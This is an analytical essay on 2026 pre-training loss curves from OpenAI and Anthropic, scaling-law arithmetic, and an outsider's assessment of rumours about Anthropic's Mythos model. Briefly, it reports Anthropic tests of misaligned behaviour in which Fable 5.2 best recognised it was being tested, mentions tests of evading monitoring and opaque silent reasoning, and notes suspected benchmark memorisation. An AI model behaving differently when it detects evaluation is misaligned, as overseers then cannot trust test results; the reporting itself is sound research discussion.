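Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026 to support a proposal that developers set common limits using loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The chart covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each pre-trained model's log-perplexity on the same text from its own codebase, having kept that text out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives rounded values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives values for several later models.

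| Model | Year | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to an even choice among 2.7 tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra's to an even choice among 2.1. Over 20 typical tokens of this code, that difference makes the actual text about 100 times as probable under GPT-6.2 Astra as under GPT-3.5.

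According to overfeed.news, a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI linked the mathematics results to that loss only after they appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70, however, is a forecast that people can check.

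### How sharp the break is

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the ratio between about 4 and 10, depending on how the trend is fitted.

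The two rates give very different dates for OpenAI's next window. At the 2026 rate, getting from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 takes under three months, and getting to 0.68 takes four. At the earlier rate, reaching those values takes about 17 and 28 months, respectively.

If the steeper line passes close to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss at the break was about 0.88, and the old line would have reached about 0.86 by November. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 is therefore about 12% below the old trend. Loss forecasts normally miss by only about 1%, but this gap doesn't show that the run beat its forecast. The trend is drawn against dates and takes no account of compute, so OpenAI may have forecast 0.761 exactly.

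The earlier rate also varied widely. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, loss fell by only 0.008, or about 0.004 a year. It fell ten times as much from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in at most 15 months. A single line through all these models averages a quick fall and a long flat stretch, so "seven times faster" is a poor guide to how unusual 2026 was.

Mowshowitz reads the flat stretch as evidence that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. He dates the renewed improvement in pre-training to GPT-5.3. But he notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so most of the 2026 fall came after GPT-5.5.

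The steep line is less certain than 13 data points suggest, because a company can build several products on one pre-trained model. The identical losses of GPT-4o and o1 suggest that OpenAI did so. If the later releases also share pre-trained models, the steep line may be based on only two or three separate runs.

Release dates can also mislead, because companies release a model months after they finish pre-training it, and that delay can change. If a laboratory finished a series of models over 15 months but released them over nine, a chart of release dates would make its progress look 1.7 times as fast as it was. Adding an unreleased model makes the end of the curve steeper still, because that model appears on the chart without the usual delay. METR's decision to leave it out was therefore sensible.

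A deliberate pause has the opposite effect. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The delay will flatten Anthropic's curve of loss against date without changing the loss it can reach with a given amount of compute.

### The same fall with different amounts of compute

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart again with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. A small calculation shows how much that would add.

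Suppose that the recipe OpenAI used for o3's pre-trained model follows the basic law on this code, with an invented floor of 0.50 and an exponent of 0.15. The compute-multiplier formula then gives the extra compute this recipe would need to go from 0.902 to 0.761:

((0.902 − 0.50)/(0.761 − 0.50))^(1/0.15) ≈ 18

OpenAI could have supplied this factor of 18 with more chips, a better recipe or both. All four of these histories end at 0.761:

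| Change since o3's pre-trained model | Loss forecast by the old recipe's law | Result against that forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 18 times the compute, same recipe | 0.761 | As forecast |
| 4.5 times the compute, recipe 4 times as efficient | 0.821 | 7% better |
| Same compute, recipe 18 times as efficient | 0.902 | 16% better |
| 60 times the compute, with 70% of it wasted | 0.718 | 6% worse |

In the last case, the company's largest run was a disappointment, but the published curve would be just as steep. Even in the second and third cases, the run might only match a forecast made from small runs of the better recipe.

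The factor of 18 is also uncertain. With the same exponent, a floor of 0.30 lowers it to 6, and a floor of 0.60 raises it to 66. OpenAI's curve can't narrow this range, because estimating the floor requires a fit of loss against compute.

### Two years of progress arriving at once

The LessWrong user gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) thinks public information already explains most of the break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training during those two years, and that once it fixed the problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements together and use chips it had bought in the meantime. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra leave time for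 another run. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

Two years of growth could supply the factor of 18 that the invented law requires, even if research didn't speed up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows threefold a year, which would give it nine times as much compute after two years. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data and model recipes together raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 2.5 over two years. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 22.

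GPT-4.5's loss is a reason to doubt the law behind that calculation. OpenAI's numbering suggests that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. The invented law would then forecast a loss of 0.79, but OpenAI measured 0.876. If we keep the floor at 0.50 and fit the exponent to these two models, the exponent is 0.038 instead of 0.15. With that exponent, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra is equivalent to a 16,000-fold increase in compute. If we refit the exponent without a floor, the equivalent increase is still about 5,000-fold.

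OpenAI can't have bought that much compute in under two years. Its training recipe may have improved enormously, or GPT-4.5 may have had a fault that kept its loss too high, in which case later models show what the compute should have achieved. The second explanation would fit gw's account of pre-training problems, and would mean that removing a bottleneck had looked like breaking a scaling law.

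The losses may also be on slightly different scales. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so it usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, which raises the loss per token. If it needs 5% fewer on OpenAI's code, then the loss per old token would be 0.832 for GPT-4.5 and 0.723 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the equivalent increase in compute would drop from 16,000-fold to about 80-fold. The effect is this large because the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 differ by only 0.034.

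An uncorrected change of tokenizer would also explain part of the flat stretch. GPT-4o would have been a clearly better predictor than GPT-4, but the gain would not show on the chart. The change can't explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI later switched to a tokenizer that splits code into smaller pieces.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the whole shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. A small sample could make every loss in the series too high or too low. But all the models predict the same text, which cancels much of that error when we compare their losses, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.14.

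Systematic effects are more plausible. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training mix. More code would lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase more than the loss on other text. A similar effect could arise if OpenAI's engineers used its models to write some of the held-out code, because a newer model trained on machine-written code would predict the held-out code more accurately.

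Measuring the same models on unrelated prose would help test both ideas. Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference for open models, which is mildly reassuring, but checking OpenAI's own models would be better.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

If the fall in loss made OpenAI's models much more capable, we might expect their test scores to start rising faster. METR checked the Epoch Capabilities Index and its own counterpart, the METR Capability Index, and found no break in the trend of either at the corresponding time.

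Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason in a research note on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think a model's score depends both on its pre-training loss and on how well it uses additional output tokens, the text it writes while working on a problem. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly. OpenAI's reasoning models could therefore raise the scores while loss hardly moved, and in 2026 lower loss could become the main source of improvement. The scores might then keep rising at the same rate even though the loss curve bent sharply.

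METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. One way to test the hypothesis would be to give every model the same low limit on output tokens. If it is right, the break should be easier to see in those scores than in the usual ones.

A simpler possible explanation is that loss on one company's code fell faster than loss on the kinds of text that matter for most tests, in which case there is no break in general ability to explain. The pre-trained models' scores, before any reasoning training, would help distinguish these explanations.

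### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve and scores on AECI, the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows some of the values given in 机器之心's article. The article puts the release of Fable 5.2 in September, but the table uses 9 November, the date Anthropic released the model.

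| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
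| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same loss to three decimals. Fable 5.1's loss is only slightly lower, while Fable 5.2 and the internal models have clearly lower losses.

Anthropic's loss figures are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that its models predict code better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each laboratory uses its own data and units. The units alone could account for most of the difference. If a token covers four bytes on average, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 nats per token is about 0.27 bits per byte. The code in Anthropic's data may also be more repetitive, which would make it easier to predict.

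The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes can be compared. But slopes in nats per token can't be compared with slopes in bits per byte, so percentages are safer. From March 2023 to November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by 16%, from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 24%, from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. These percentages don't show which company improved more, because the lowest achievable loss may differ between the two codebases, and Anthropic may have had more easy improvements left to make in 2023.

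According to Techkoll, METR added a comment to its earlier analysis saying that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

The values in the table are weak evidence for a break at Anthropic. Loss fell by about 0.027 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 0.016 a year up to Mythos Preview. From Mythos Preview in April to Fable 5.2 in November, the annual rate was 0.022, slightly lower than in the first period. 2026 looks unusual only when the internal models are included, because the annual rate from Mythos Preview to the November internal model is 0.043.

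That last figure compares a release date with the date of an unreleased model. The August internal model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, about three months later. If Mythos Preview also existed for three months before its release, the rate drops from 0.043 to 0.030, close to the rate in 2023 and early 2024.

### A ceiling on Anthropic's compute

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. Kaplan credits rapid improvements in algorithms and considers loss a much better guide to capability than a run's total compute. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

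A ceiling like this on compute limits how much of a fall in loss extra compute can explain. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and Fable 5.2 took just under 10^26, about 3.3 times as much. With an exponent of 0.15, lowering the loss from 0.279 to 0.237 would take 6 times the compute if the loss floor is 0.10, and 14 times if it is 0.15. The training recipe would then have to be roughly 2 to 4 times as efficient to make up the difference.

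The calculation uses an invented starting figure and assumes that Fable 5.2 is under the ceiling. McCandlish said "most", so the largest models could be exceptions. The ceiling supports the view that better recipes lowered the loss, but it doesn't show that the results surprised Anthropic.

### Kaplan's objections to using loss alone

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he objects to making it the only basis for a shared limit.

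Loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower AECI score (137 against 149). A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

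Developers could also easily make their loss look worse by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training, adding other training objectives, or letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. These changes need not harm the finished product after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low loss. A high capability score is harder to hide, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or report false results.

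The same weakness matters even without deliberate manipulation. If OpenAI changed its end-of-training schedule in 2026, or began formatting its training code more like the test set, loss could fall without much improvement in the finished models. That would be consistent with the lack of a break in capability scores, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

Kaplan's other objection is about safety. If a limit restricted only pre-training, laboratories might compensate by applying more reinforcement learning to smaller models. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because flaws in how the training rewards a model can teach it bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misaligned behaviour was less common in the larger ones, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, since Fable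 5.2 was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warns that laboratories held back by a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### AI-assisted research and better recipes

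AI that speeds up research could lower loss by helping a laboratory find better recipes sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

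METR had access to internal data, so its conclusion is more valuable than an outsider's guess. But readers can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread started in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on the public Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled once, in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year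 later.

Loss curves can help distinguish the two explanations, because reinforcement learning hardly changes pre-training loss. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should have started rising faster without loss falling faster. If METR is right that AI assistance improved research across the board, loss should have started falling faster too. The released models' loss fell at about the same rate in 2026 as in 2023 and early 2024, which fits nostalgebraist's explanation somewhat better. The internal models give some support to METR's, but there are only three of them. AI could also have sped up post-training research without affecting pre-training much.

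Faster research also can't explain OpenAI's break unless it was much more than twice as fast. Under the invented law for OpenAI's code, improving the recipe by a factor of 1.57 in a year lowers a loss of 0.902 by about 0.026. Doubling the speed of research squares that factor and lowers the loss by about 0.051. The measured loss fell at a rate of 0.156 a year in 2026, so most of the fall would still have to come from extra compute, stored-up improvements or a change in the data.

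OpenAI's own forecast supports the same conclusion. Pachocki expects that a wave of fundamental advances in pre-training, with AI contributing to the discoveries, could come as soon as 2027. He probably wouldn't have placed that wave in the future if he thought AI-made discoveries had already caused most of the fall in 2026.

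## Judging a claim from outside: the 2026 rumour about Anthropic's Mythos

The rumour is that Mythos beat its scaling-law forecast. Anthropic has since released the model's pre-training loss, 0.250, but has never published the forecast or the training compute. Outsiders therefore have to judge the claim from the company's spending, the model's price, speed and test scores, and a few remarks by Anthropic's staff.

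### How the rumour grew

The public version of the rumour goes back to Andrew Curran, who posts about AI news. In March 2026 he passed on a story that a very large training run had performed above expectations. People retelling it changed "above expectations" to "twice as good as the scaling laws predicted", and then to a claim of an architectural breakthrough at Anthropic.

Fortune confirmed much less than the rumour claimed. Its reporters found about 3,000 internal Anthropic files in an unsecured data store, including a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. According to the draft, Mythos scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model, in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic told Fortune that it was testing a new model, which it called "a step change" and its most capable so far. That statement compares Mythos with Anthropic's earlier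 models, not with a forecast. A laboratory that greatly increases its compute can get a step change that matches its scaling-law forecast.

| Claim | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The new model is "a step change" | Anthropic, to Fortune | Company statement |
| It scores far above Opus 4.6 | Leaked draft, later the system card | Company statement |
| The run took about 10^27 FLOP | Outsiders, from Anthropic's supply of chips | Inference |
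| The run beat its forecast | Curran's posts | Unconfirmed rumour |
| It was twice as good as forecast | Retellings | Embellishment |
| Anthropic made an architectural breakthrough | Retellings | Inference told as fact |

The newsletter Neural Foundry goes from "surprisingly good" to "new architecture" by arguing that, if Mythos is a visible jump and not a routine step, the most plausible explanation is a better way of turning extreme scale into capability. Its only evidence for this breakthrough is the jump that the breakthrough is meant to explain. The claim "twice as good" is no firmer, because it could mean a compute multiplier of 2 or of about 50, depending on what doubled.

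A later case shows how quickly this can happen. In August 2026 Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorized that Anthropic had already trained a Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) reports that AI news accounts were sharing the idea with siren emojis within about a day.

The original rumour could still be true, since people at a laboratory do talk to outsiders and Mythos did turn out to be a strong model. But even if a hundred accounts repeat Curran's posts, they add no independent evidence for it.

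### Estimating the size of a hidden run

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. Anyone can make a rough version of that estimate from money:

FLOP = (spending on the run ÷ price of a chip-hour) × 3,600 × top speed × utilization

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and that this spending grows fourfold a year. At that growth rate, Anthropic would have been spending about $17 billion a year at the start of 2026, when Mythos was probably in training. The other inputs below are assumptions, based on a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second.

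| Input | Central value | Could be wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly compute spending at the time | $17 billion | 1.4 |
| Length of the run | 3 months | 1.4 |
| Share of spending that went to the run | 20% | 2.5 |
| Price of a chip-hour | $2 | 1.5 |
| Utilization | 40% | 1.35 |

Three months of spending is $4.25 billion. 20% of that is $850 million, which buys 425 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the five errors are independent, their combined effect is a factor of about 3, so the estimate ranges from roughly 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

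Greenblatt's guess is inside that range, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates start from how much compute Anthropic could afford. The least certain input is the share of spending that went to the main run, since serving customers, running experiments and reinforcement learning all use the same chips. If the main run took 3% of spending instead of 20%, the estimate would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

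A second estimate uses price. Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, cost about five times as much per token as Opus. A token's price depends partly on how much computation it takes, so some observers concluded that the model was about five times larger. Suppose Opus 4.6 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, an invented figure.

- If Mythos has five times the active parameters and trained on the same amount of text, it took 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.
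- If Anthropic also used five times as much text, as the Chinchilla rule would recommend, it took 1.25 × 10^27.
- If half of the price ratio is a higher profit margin, the model is only 2.5 times larger. It then took between 1.25 × 10^26 and 3.1 × 10^26, again depending on the text.

If the figure for Opus could be off by a factor of two either way, the range runs from about 6 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^27. The profit margin is a serious problem for this estimate, because Anthropic sold Mythos Preview only to selected partners and had no reason to price it near cost.

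Release dates help narrow down when a run took place, which matters when a company's compute is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, dating the run six months too late doubles the estimate of the compute available for it. Anthropic was already testing Mythos in March, so the relevant chips are those it had over the winter.

Speed is less helpful for judging a model's size. A larger model is usually slower because the chips have to read its active parameters from memory to write each token. But a company can speed up a large model by spreading it over more chips, or by using a small model to draft tokens for the large one to check.

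Outsiders can infer something about a model's total size from the memory of the hardware that serves it. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* uses this method to infer that Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro probably have several trillion parameters each. Training compute depends on active parameters, though, which can be a small fraction of the total.

Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which points to a smaller run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports his clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Nesov thinks Mythos may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guesses that the models below that figure include Opus 4.5 to 4.8. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that McCandlish credits many of the recent gains to better algorithms and thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently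 than its rivals.

If Mythos Preview was among the models below 10^26 FLOP, the popular guess at its training compute was more than ten times too high. The explanation for its performance would also change. The refitted Chinchilla formula forecasts a loss of 1.859 for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If a run of 10^26 FLOP reached the same loss, it would beat its forecast by 1.1%, and its recipe would have to be ten times as efficient as the old one.

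### What response times show about architecture

Standard attention in a transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a prompt quadruples the number of comparisons, while most of the model's other work only doubles. An outsider can look for this pattern by sending longer and longer prompts and measuring how long the first token of the answer takes to arrive.

Epoch AI did this in September 2026 with prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It switched off reasoning, asked for a one-word answer and fitted this curve to the times:

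Time to first token = α + β·x + γ·x²

Here x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens, and γ measures the quadratic part. The table gives times calculated from the fits. The ranges for γ come from a second fit that treats outliers differently.

| Model | Requests | Time at 850,000 tokens | Share from the quadratic part | 95% range for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 11.2 s | 52% | 6.8 to 9.1 |
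| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 18.0 s | 42% | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | 11.5 s | None | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 20.2 s | 6% | −6.3 to 9.7 |

Epoch AI concludes that the two companies made very different architectural choices. The evidence is strong for Sonnet 5, but Epoch AI calls the Opus 5 result inconclusive. The Opus 5 times were so noisy that the range for γ includes zero but also overlaps with the ranges for both GPT models.

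Several designs could produce Sonnet's straight line. Some open models replace three of every four attention layers with a kind whose compute grows linearly with context length, which cuts the quadratic part to a quarter. Others limit each token's attention to a selection of earlier tokens or a window of recent ones. A quarter of Sol's γ would be 2.6, still above Sonnet's range, so Anthropic may have reduced the quadratic part by more than the three-in-four design does. But this comparison assumes that the two models are similar in size and hardware, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they are.

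The serving system can also affect how response time grows with prompt length. If a company assigned more chips to longer prompts, response time could grow linearly while the arithmetic grew quadratically. The pattern can also change between neighbouring versions, as when γ fell by 59% from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol. Epoch AI did not time Mythos, so extending the Sonnet 5 result to it is a guess.

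Even if the guess is correct, it would hardly explain a low pre-training loss. In the fit for Sol, the quadratic part accounts for under 1% of the length-dependent time at 8,000 tokens. If most pre-training uses passages of about that length, removing the quadratic part would save almost no compute. Attention that takes less compute helps much more in reinforcement learning on long agent tasks, where the context may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. It could raise test scores through that training without changing pre-training loss.

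You can't detect looping from response times either. Running a block r times multiplies both the linear and quadratic parts of its compute by r, so response time grows with input length as it would in a deeper model with no loops.

### How big the jump was

The best evidence for an unusual result comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results and safety assessments. Anthropic plotted its models' scores on AECI, its internal capability index, and measured how much the trend had steepened.

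| Where the trend is split | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The two ratios differ so much because very few models come after either split. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the 67.4 figure would have been about half as large. The distance from the old line is a steadier measure. Anthropic later put it at 5.8 points, which is about five months of progress at the earlier pace of 13.6 points a year.

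Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI models, and says it interviewed the people involved to confirm this. It would not publish the details, though it gave outside reviewers more information. The company had a reason to play down AI assistance, since its safety policy treats AI-accelerated progress as a danger sign, but it had no obvious reason to credit research rather than a bigger training run. The statement is therefore some evidence that compute doesn't explain all of the gains. It doesn't show how much came from architecture rather than from research on data, optimizers or reinforcement learning.

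Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was 1.0 point above the old line, within the normal error. If Anthropic had found a recipe that improves models of every size, and had used it for Opus 4.7, that model should have been well above the line too. This is evidence that Mythos's advantage is tied to its size, but only modest evidence, because Anthropic may have built Opus 4.7 on a model it pre-trained before any such discovery.

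Anthropic published charts of AI-assisted coding in which Mythos appears as a sudden step, and suggested that faster coding leads to faster AI progress. The blogger nostalgebraist would bet instead that Mythos was simply a much larger run. nostalgebraist argues that writing code faster doesn't make data centres open sooner, so a larger model would appear as a step between two plateaus, which is how the charts look. One commenter objected that training recipes also become more efficient every year, so better research can substitute for chips. McCandlish's later statement strengthens that objection, as does Opus 5.5, from the tier below Mythos, which had reached a loss of 0.243 by September, according to 机器之心.

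The jump looks smaller on the public index than on Anthropic's own. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, reconstructed a public index score from published test results and put Mythos Preview about one month ahead of the trend across all companies, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. A different choice of tests gave two months ahead. Much of the difference from Anthropic's figure of five months may come from the baseline. Anthropic's chart contains only its own models, so if those had been trailing the industry, catching up would look like a break from the trend.

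The analysis also gives reasons to doubt some of the coding scores. Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. An OpenAI audit had found that at least 16% of those problems were faulty, many because they rejected correct solutions. To score that high, the model must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, which suggests it had seen some of the answers. Its best result on a sounder test was on SWE-bench Pro, where it scored about three months ahead of trend. But Anthropic's check for memorized answers gave a higher median probability of memorization on SWE-bench Pro (42%) than on SWE-bench Verified (35%), so either SWE-bench Pro has leaked too or the check is unreliable.

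Cybersecurity was supposed to be Mythos's great strength, but the independent evidence conflicts. *How good is Mythos?* pools tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Microsoft and others, and puts Mythos 0.75 months ahead of trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put Mythos around seven months ahead. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds a working attack from a known weakness, which may be where Mythos improved most. Epoch AI's index uses more tests, so a real lead in that skill seems likely, but the evidence for a lead across all of cybersecurity is weaker.

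In one of the Institute's tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a moderate gain was enough to produce a well-known result. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had never finished, but its best attempt completed 28 steps. GPT-5.5 later finished twice.

If Mowshowitz is right that GPT-5.5's pre-training loss was about the same as GPT-4.5's, OpenAI matched Mythos on these tests without an exceptional pre-training run. In that case, we can't infer from Mythos's scores that Anthropic had one.

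### OpenMythos and the looping hypothesis

The most specific theory about Mythos's architecture is OpenMythos, public code for a looped transformer by the programmer Kye Gomez. Gomez presents it as a theoretical reconstruction of Mythos from published research and says the project has no connection with Anthropic. The few ordinary layers at the start and end each run once, and a block between them runs up to 16 times in the smallest version. The code uses a method from Prairie and colleagues' *Parcae* to stop the repeated passes from amplifying the signal out of control.

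The looping theory has some appeal. Saunshi and colleagues proved in 2025 that a looped transformer can imitate steps of written reasoning inside the model, one step per pass, so a laboratory that wanted stronger reasoning without storing more parameters might well try looping. But there is no evidence that Anthropic did. Running OpenMythos can show whether its code trains stably, but not whether the code resembles Claude. In published experiments, the gains from looping at equal compute have also been small or negative, so looping alone would be unlikely to cause a large surprise.

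Three observations would bear on the hypothesis:

- **Arithmetic per stored parameter.** A model that did clearly more than the usual two operations per stored parameter for each token would almost certainly be reusing its layers. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the two numbers, but outsiders can measure neither.
- **Silent reasoning.** A looped model might solve longer chains of steps without writing anything down. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on Mythos Preview, treats such opaque reasoning as a capability relevant to safety. A high score would not be enough, though. Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls, so the comparison has to be with an ordinary model of equal loss.
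- **Time per token.** Some looped models, OpenMythos included, can stop early on easy tokens. Hard text would then come out more slowly than easy text of the same length. Unfortunately, drafting with a small model has the same effect, because the large model accepts more of the drafts when the text is easy. If Mythos always makes the same number of passes, timing reveals nothing.

### Weighing the four explanations

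Bayes' rule can combine this evidence. It takes a starting probability for each explanation, multiplies it by how likely each piece of evidence would be if that explanation were true, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The four explanations are possible main causes of the story that Mythos far exceeded its forecast.

- **More compute:** the run was much larger than its predecessors and finished about where Anthropic's own forecast put it. Observers mistook the jump for a broken scaling law.
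- **Better recipe:** new data, tuning, optimizers or reinforcement learning did most of the work.
- **New architecture:** a new model design did most of the work.
- **Faulty forecast or exaggeration:** the fitted curve was too pessimistic, or the story grew in the telling.

All the numbers in the table are the author's illustration, not measurements. Anthropic's remarks about human research, algorithms and the 10^26 ceiling are in one row because they come from the same company, so they are not independent.

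| | More compute | Better recipe | New architecture | Faulty forecast or exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 35% | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Mythos is 5.8 points above Anthropic's own trend | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Public tests put it one or two months ahead, and GPT-5.5 ties it on several | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| It costs about five times as much as Opus | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
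| Opus 4.7 is back on the old trend | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Anthropic credits research and says most 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Final probability | 40% | 25% | 8% | 27% |

The product for the "more compute" explanation is 0.35 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.25, or 0.0172. Dividing this by 0.0432, the sum of all four products, gives the explanation a probability of 40%. The table leaves out latency measurements because nobody timed Mythos, and the lack of measurements is about equally likely under every explanation.

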